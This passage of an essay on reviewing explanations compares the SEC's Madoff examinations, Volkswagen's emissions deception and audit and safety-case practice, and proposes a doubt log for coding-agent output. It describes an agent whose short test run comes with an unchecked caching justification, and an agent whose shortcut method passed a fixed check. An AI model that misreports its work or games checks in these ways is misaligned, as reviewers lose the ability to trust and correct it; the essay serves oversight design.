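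The SEC's staff had doubts about Madoff. In 2004, examiners found another firm's internal emails, which explained step by step why he could not be trading options as he claimed. The examiners thought the emails showed "some suspicion as to whether Madoff is trading at all". They also caught Madoff in contradictions, but they either disregarded these or asked him about them and accepted his answers, even when those seemed implausible.

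Several times the staff came close to checking with someone else.

| Inquiry | Independent source | What the staff did |
|---|---|---|
| Examination, 1992 | The depository that records holdings of US securities | Got the depository's records from Madoff |
| First examination, 2004–05 | Trade data from NASD, the brokers' regulatory body | Drafted a request but never sent it, saying the data would take too long to review |
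| Second examination, 2004–05 | The institution that Madoff said cleared his trades | Learned that his account showed no activity, and did not follow it up |
| Investigation opened in 2006 | NASD | Learned that he held no options on the date in question, and went no further |
| The same investigation | European firms that he said he traded with | Drafted a letter and decided not to send it |

Kotz believes that completing almost any of these checks would have exposed the fraud. In the third and fourth rows, the staff already had the evidence. A firm trading on the scale Madoff claimed would rarely have an empty account, so a reply of "no activity" was far more likely if he was lying. There might have been an innocent explanation, such as a second account elsewhere, but nobody looked for one. The staff would have found these replies harder to ignore if they had written down beforehand what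 an empty account would mean.

In both examinations in 2004–05, the SEC's examiners looked mainly for front-running, which means trading ahead of clients' orders for one's own profit. Evidence that Madoff was not front-running could not show that his trades existed. The examiners closed both cases with many questions unanswered. Madoff then told hesitant investors that the SEC had examined him, which helped to end their doubts.

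Kotz found no evidence that personal ties or senior officials had influenced the inquiries. But he started from a known fraud, so his findings can't show how often honest firms give examiners strange answers.

### Volkswagen's explanations

Volkswagen also lied to its regulators, but they eventually got the truth. According to the account agreed in the company's 2017 plea agreement with the US Department of Justice, Volkswagen employees learned in March 2014 that researchers at West Virginia University had measured the exhaust of diesel cars on the road. Two Volkswagens had emitted up to about 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, although such cars passed the official laboratory tests.

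The California Air Resources Board (CARB), working with the federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), asked Volkswagen why. Volkswagen's supervisors decided to hide the software responsible while appearing to cooperate. Their employees blamed driving patterns and technical problems, and offered repairs. CARB asked increasingly specific questions and ran further tests. Volkswagen recalled cars for a software update, but according to the EPA's notice of violation, CARB's tests in May 2015 found that the update brought only a limited improvement.

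The regulators then threatened not to certify the 2016 models, which Volkswagen could not sell without a certificate. On 18 August 2015, supervisors approved a script for deceiving the regulators again at a meeting the next day. An employee disobeyed the script and told CARB that some cars treated their exhaust differently during tests. Volkswagen formally admitted the deception on 3 September.

Earlier that year, CARB had made much the same mistake as the SEC, so it was not simply more sceptical. In January 2015 it refused to approve Volkswagen's larger, 3-litre diesels until Audi, the subsidiary that made their engines, confirmed that they did not have the same problem. On 24 March, Audi employees falsely assured CARB of this in a presentation, and CARB approved the cars the next day. In November, Audi admitted that those engines also contained software for cheating in tests.

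CARB withheld approval from the same company in both cases, so the most useful comparison is what it required to end its doubt. For the smaller engines, it had road measurements that the company's explanations had to account for, and it checked the proposed repair by testing cars. For the larger engines, it asked for a confirmation, which Audi could give whether or not the cars cheated. What the company had to produce mattered as much as the pressure of having approval withheld.

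The SEC, by contrast, never settled what evidence would clear Madoff, and he could carry on with his business while examiners waited for answers. Part of the difference comes from the circumstances, since outsiders can measure a car's exhaust but can't easily see a fund's trades. CARB also needed 17 months and a disobedient employee to get the admission, and Volkswagen kept selling cars with the software during that time.

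The regulators kept checking after Volkswagen's admission. *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* records that EPA announced within a month that it would screen cars for such software in its compliance programmes. CARB gave Volkswagen 45 business days to propose a repair and later rejected the proposal, as reported in *Air Resources Board rejects VW 2-liter diesel recall plan*. The admission explained the high emissions, but it didn't show that the new repair would lower them.

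### Why auditors may not rely on asking

Auditors regularly have to judge explanations from the people whose accounts they are checking. In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets the rules for audits of listed companies. Its evidence standard, *AS 1105*, says that questioning a company's staff "by itself, does not provide sufficient audit evidence" to reduce the risk of a wrong conclusion to an acceptable level. Auditors should still question staff, but they also have to obtain other evidence.

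Several of the standard's other rules would have helped the SEC, and they apply equally well to the reviewer with the forty-second test run:

- Evidence from a knowledgeable independent source is generally more reliable than evidence from inside the company, and evidence that the auditor obtains directly is more reliable than evidence obtained indirectly.
- If a company passes on electronic records from an outside source, the auditor should find out how it handled them, and either test whether it altered them or test its controls over them. The depository records that Madoff handed over in 1992 were on paper or not, but they raise the same problem, and so does a test log that a coding agent pastes into its report.
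- More evidence of the same type can't make up for poor quality. A reasoning trace and a summary that repeat the agent's explanation are more evidence of the same type.
- If sources conflict, or the auditor doubts that information is reliable, the auditor should do whatever is necessary "to resolve the matter".

International auditing rules are moving in the same direction. *International Standard on Auditing 240 (Revised)* (IAASB, 2025), the fraud standard from the board that sets auditing standards for much of the world, applies to financial periods that begin on or after 15 December 2026. It builds on the existing duty of professional scepticism, which requires auditors to plan and carry out their work recognising that the accounts may be materially wrong (IAASB, 2025). A companion announcement (IAASB, 2025) stresses a questioning mindset, attention to contradictory evidence and challenges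 to management's assumptions. According to MindBridge's *ISA 240 (Revised)*, a commentary by an audit software company, the standard also drops a sentence that let auditors accept records as genuine unless they had reason to believe otherwise.

Standards of this kind don't guarantee that auditors will follow up. The Journal of Accountancy describes an experiment from the 1990s that presented auditors with an unexpected change in a company's figures and management's explanation for it. When management had an explicit incentive and little evidence corroborated the explanation, only 56% of the auditors increased their planned testing. Some of the others may have thought their existing plans were thorough enough, but extra testing is most valuable in cases like this.

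A second experiment is more relevant to AI. *The Effect of Client vs. Decision Aid as a Source of Explanations* gave auditors explanations that did not fully account for a change in the figures. The auditors rated the same explanations as more sufficient when they came from a computerised decision aid than when they came from the client. Auditors know that a client may want to mislead them, but they may regard software as neutral. If reviewers treat a coding agent the same way, they will give its explanations more weight than a colleague's, even though the agent is explaining its own work.

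Auditors may also judge a test by its result. *Why Do Auditors Over-Rely on Weak Analytical Procedures?* (2004) investigates whether a favourable result leads auditors to rely on a weak test because they pay too little attention to its precision. This mistake is harder to make if auditors have to assess the test's strength before they see the result.

When auditors find an error in the accounts, they usually ask management how it happened. In *Explaining Away Intentional Misstatements*, Hamilton, Smith and Carlisle distinguish two replies a dishonest manager might give, an excuse that makes the error seem accidental and a justification that makes it seem appropriate. The caching story is a justification, because it presents the short test run as normal. An agent that said it had skipped the tests by mistake would be offering an excuse, but the reviewer would at least know that the tests still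 had to run.

### Doubts that stay on the record

Engineers who build aircraft, railways and nuclear plants often have to write a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In writing one, they naturally collect reasons for confidence. Some also record defeaters, which are reasons to doubt the argument's claims, evidence or reasoning.

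In *Eliminative Argumentation*, Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein (2015) developed one way to keep a doubt open until it is resolved. Their main example is a light that should come on when someone presses a switch. An engineer lists the reasons it might not: the bulb could be faulty, the power could be off, or the wiring could be disconnected. Her confidence grows as she eliminates these reasons. To rule out a faulty bulb, she shakes it and hears no rattle. She then records two doubts about this test as separate entries: she might be hard of hearing, which would make the evidence bad, or the bulb might be of a type that doesn't rattle when it fails, in which case good evidence wouldn't support the conclusion.

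The method also has her record how many doubts she has eliminated. If she has eliminated two of three, she writes 2|3. This isn't a probability of 67%, because the remaining doubt may be the one that matters, and she may have missed a fourth.

Assurance 2.0, a method that Bloomfield and Rushby set out in a 2020 manifesto, keeps the usual positive argument but attaches specific doubts to it, called defeaters. Engineers can refute a defeater with a separate argument and evidence, find that it is correct and so have to change the system or the safety case, or accept it as a residual doubt and explain why the remaining risk is tolerable. In each case the defeater can stay on record, so that a later assessor sees the doubt and how the engineers dealt with it.

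A reply to a defeater can have defeaters too. In the running example, the reviewer would record the caching explanation under the short test run as a proposed refutation, and under that the defeater that the tool may have treated repaired code as unchanged. Anyone who opened the record would see that this objection was still unanswered, whereas in an ordinary conversation the plausible reply comes last and seems to settle the matter.

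Researchers have begun to apply these methods to AI. In *Assessing Confidence in Frontier AI Safety Cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) used Assurance 2.0 on an argument that an AI model is not capable enough to give serious help with cyberattacks. They found it hard to quantify their confidence, although trying helped them improve the argument. They also proposed a way to decide which defeaters to investigate first, which matters because a large safety case can raise more doubts than anyone has time to investigate. This work shows that people can write such a case for an AI model, but not that reviewers who use one make fewer mistakes.

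### A procedure for the forty-second test run

The reviewer's team could combine these practices in a short record for each serious doubt.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Output in doubt | Repair to the double-charging fault |
| Reason for doubt | Tests took 40 seconds instead of 12 minutes |
| Chance of error | 57% |
| What would resolve the doubt | All tests pass on a machine with no stored results, including a double-charging test that fails on the old code |
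| What would confirm it | The double-charging test fails on the new code |
| Agent's explanation | The test tool reused stored results (not checked) |
| Who closes the doubt | An engineer who has not discussed it with the agent |
| How it ended | Resolved, confirmed, or approved while unresolved |

The reviewer fills in the first five rows before she asks the agent anything. She has no explanation to defend or attack yet, so she is more likely to choose a test that suits her doubt than one that suits the agent's explanation. The record also preserves her estimate of 57%. If she later feels sure that the repair is sound, she can see how much her opinion has changed and look for the evidence that changed it.

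She then asks the agent, since its reply may point to something she can check. But under the procedure, the reply cannot close the doubt. The team's own build server runs the tests, and a person, not the agent, writes the test for double charging.

A second engineer decides whether the result meets the condition. Jones and colleagues found that a conversation with an assistant can lead even confident people to give up a correct answer, and a reviewer who has just questioned the agent cannot easily tell whether its reply has influenced her. The second engineer should therefore see the doubt, the condition and the test result before the agent's explanation. Nobody has measured how much this would help, and it will help little if the second engineer simply trusts the reviewer.

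Sometimes the team will have to approve a change before it has the evidence. It then records the change as "approved while unresolved", with a name, a reason and a date for looking at it again. This is the most important entry to record honestly, because it lets the team learn from its decisions. If the team follows up its unresolved approvals and the first 59 are all sound, it can be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of such approvals are faulty, as long as it keeps approving similar changes. If several are faulty, the team has been approving changes too readily.

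### When to stop testing

Sometimes no single test can settle a doubt. If the fault only appears in the real shop, the reviewer has to release the repair to a few customers, watch their orders, and decide when she has seen enough. She might stop as soon as the results look good, or keep asking for more evidence because she still feels uneasy.

The statistician Abraham Wald solved this problem during the Second World War, when the American military wanted to inspect ammunition without testing more of it than necessary. Wald's sequential test, published in 1945, has two thresholds. Let *α* be the acceptable chance of rejecting a sound repair and *β* the acceptable chance of approving a failed one. After each order, the reviewer multiplies the likelihood ratios of everything she has observed so far, and then follows a fixed rule:

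- approve if the product is at or below *β* / (1 − *α*)
- reject if the product is at or above (1 − *β*) / *α*
- otherwise, observe another order.

Suppose she will approve when the chance of error is 5% and reject when it is 95%. If the chance starts at 57%, the product has to fall to about 0.039 for approval or rise to 14.25 for rejection. By Wald's formulas, she would then approve about 4% of failed repairs and reject about 7% of sound ones.

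Suppose also that 2% of orders show a duplicate charge if the repair has failed. If it has worked, 0.2% still seem to show one, because some customers buy the same thing twice. An order without a duplicate has a likelihood ratio of 0.98 / 0.998, or about 0.982, and a duplicate has a ratio of 10. The reviewer can approve the repair after 178 orders without a duplicate. If one duplicate appears before then, she has to continue until she has seen 306 orders in total, with no second duplicate. Two duplicates within the first 109 orders are enough to reject the repair.

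Checking the results after every order does not cause extra errors here, because the thresholds already allow for it. With an ordinary statistical test, someone who checks repeatedly and stops at the first favourable result will make errors more often than the test's stated error rate. Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz later proved that, when choosing between two fully specified possibilities, no other test with the same error rates needs fewer observations on average.

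The calculation can mislead if its assumptions are wrong. If the failed repair had halved the fault rate, so that 1% of orders showed a duplicate, 178 orders would still pass without a duplicate 17% of the time. The observations also have to be independent, and repeated explanations from the agent are not. She also needs a time limit. If the release is due while the product is still between the thresholds, she has no verdict and should log any approval as unresolved.

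### Authority to keep a doubt open

A reviewer can follow this procedure only if she is allowed to delay the work. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act partly provides for this by requiring that the people who oversee a high-risk system be able to disregard or reverse its output and to stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical traits, the article requires at least two competent people to verify a match separately before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some police and border work.

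The rule about two people resembles the second engineer's role, although it applies to every match, not just doubtful ones. The rule about automation bias is weaker, because an overseer can know about the bias and still find the caching story convincing. Article 14 does not require her to record a doubt or specify what should happen before she drops it.

*The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), a study for the research institute Data & Society, describes how much formal powers can differ from real ones. Passi and Singh observed a computational biology laboratory that was testing AI agents on ordinary research tasks. They did not test a review procedure, but they saw what reviewers need in order to find a mistake.

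In one task, an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. It used a single fly to represent the group instead of calculating an average for each fly and then averaging across the group. That fly happened to be close to the group's average, so the result fell within the permitted range and the agent passed. The scientists discovered the shortcut only when they looked at how the agent had reached its figure.

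The bad work therefore passed a check that the team had fixed in advance. The permitted range was a sensible test for a large numerical error but a poor way to detect a wrong method. A reviewer who suspected the method could have run the same code on several other groups of flies, where one animal would rarely match the group's average so closely.

The lab's lead researcher also used a quick check on a task about walking. A fly's left and right legs alternate, so a plot of their positions should show two opposing waves. If it doesn't, something has already gone wrong. But the plot can look normal even when the labels are off by one video frame, which can happen when an agent moves data between two programming languages that number frames differently. Someone who suspected that error would have to compare the labels with individual frames.

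Reading everything an agent did is rarely practical. Passi and Singh cite an experiment in which five cooperating agents exchanged 90 messages to answer a question about the birthplaces of US presidents. The answer was two words long, but the log was 7,230 words and would take about half an hour to read. A recorded doubt can make the review manageable, because the reviewer can search the log for the one step in question.

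Passi and Singh recommend that organisations decide in advance who may halt an agent, inspect its records, demand a rerun or contest an output, and give those people time to do it. Otherwise, they warn, the person in charge of oversight may take the blame for failures she had no real chance to prevent. Similarly, the reforms that Kotz, the SEC's inspector general, was considering included requiring examiners to finish every planned step before closing a case, and to check a sample of trades with independent parties whenever someone alleged fraud. The SEC would also have had to record why it did or did not act on each complaint, and who decided.

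### What the procedure costs

Under the figures assumed earlier for the coding agent, one report in ten is wrong, and 10,000 reports produce 1,050 short test runs. Rerunning the tests in all 1,050 cases would take 210 hours of machine time and expose 570 faulty repairs, or about 22 minutes of machine time per faulty repair, plus the time people spend on the records. Only 9 sound repairs would fail the rerun by accident.

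The rule becomes less worthwhile as the agent improves. If one report in a thousand were wrong, it would require about 500 reruns to expose 6 faulty repairs, or nearly 18 hours of computing per faulty repair. About 10 sound repairs would fail as well, so most failures would be false alarms. But a short run would then raise the chance of error only to 1.2%, below the 5% at which the reviewer approves, so she would have no reason to open a doubt, at least for a fault this serious. A team therefore has to keep its estimates up to date, or it will keep investigating warning signs that no longer mean much.

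People's time is usually scarcer than machine time. Suppose the second engineer needs half an hour on average to deal with a doubt. In the simplest mathematical model of a queue, a doubt waits two hours on average if that engineer is busy 80% of the time, and nine and a half hours if the engineer is busy 95% of the time. A small rise in the number of doubts can therefore create a long backlog and a strong temptation to close doubts without reading them.

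Waiting can also do harm, because the old code keeps charging some customers twice while the reviewer holds back the repair. If the repair is unlikely to make anything worse, she may do better to release it at once and log it as approved with the doubt unresolved.

A review procedure can't keep a doubt open if people follow it only on paper. In 2006 a Nimrod, a British military reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, concluded in 2009 that the aircraft's safety case, the documented argument that it was safe to fly, had become a paperwork exercise because the people preparing it assumed the Nimrod was safe. The contractor had left many hazards open without making this clear to its customer. A log of doubts about AI outputs could fail in the same way if reviewers marked a doubt "resolved" whenever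 an explanation sounded reasonable.

To test whether its procedure works, a team can pick some closed doubts at random and ask someone else to find the evidence that closed each one. If the log entry leads only to the agent's explanation, the reviewer closed the doubt without resolving it. The team can also plant a few known faults and check whether reviewers wrongly mark any as resolved. Both checks take time, but a team can run them on a small sample, and they don't depend on how convinced anyone felt.
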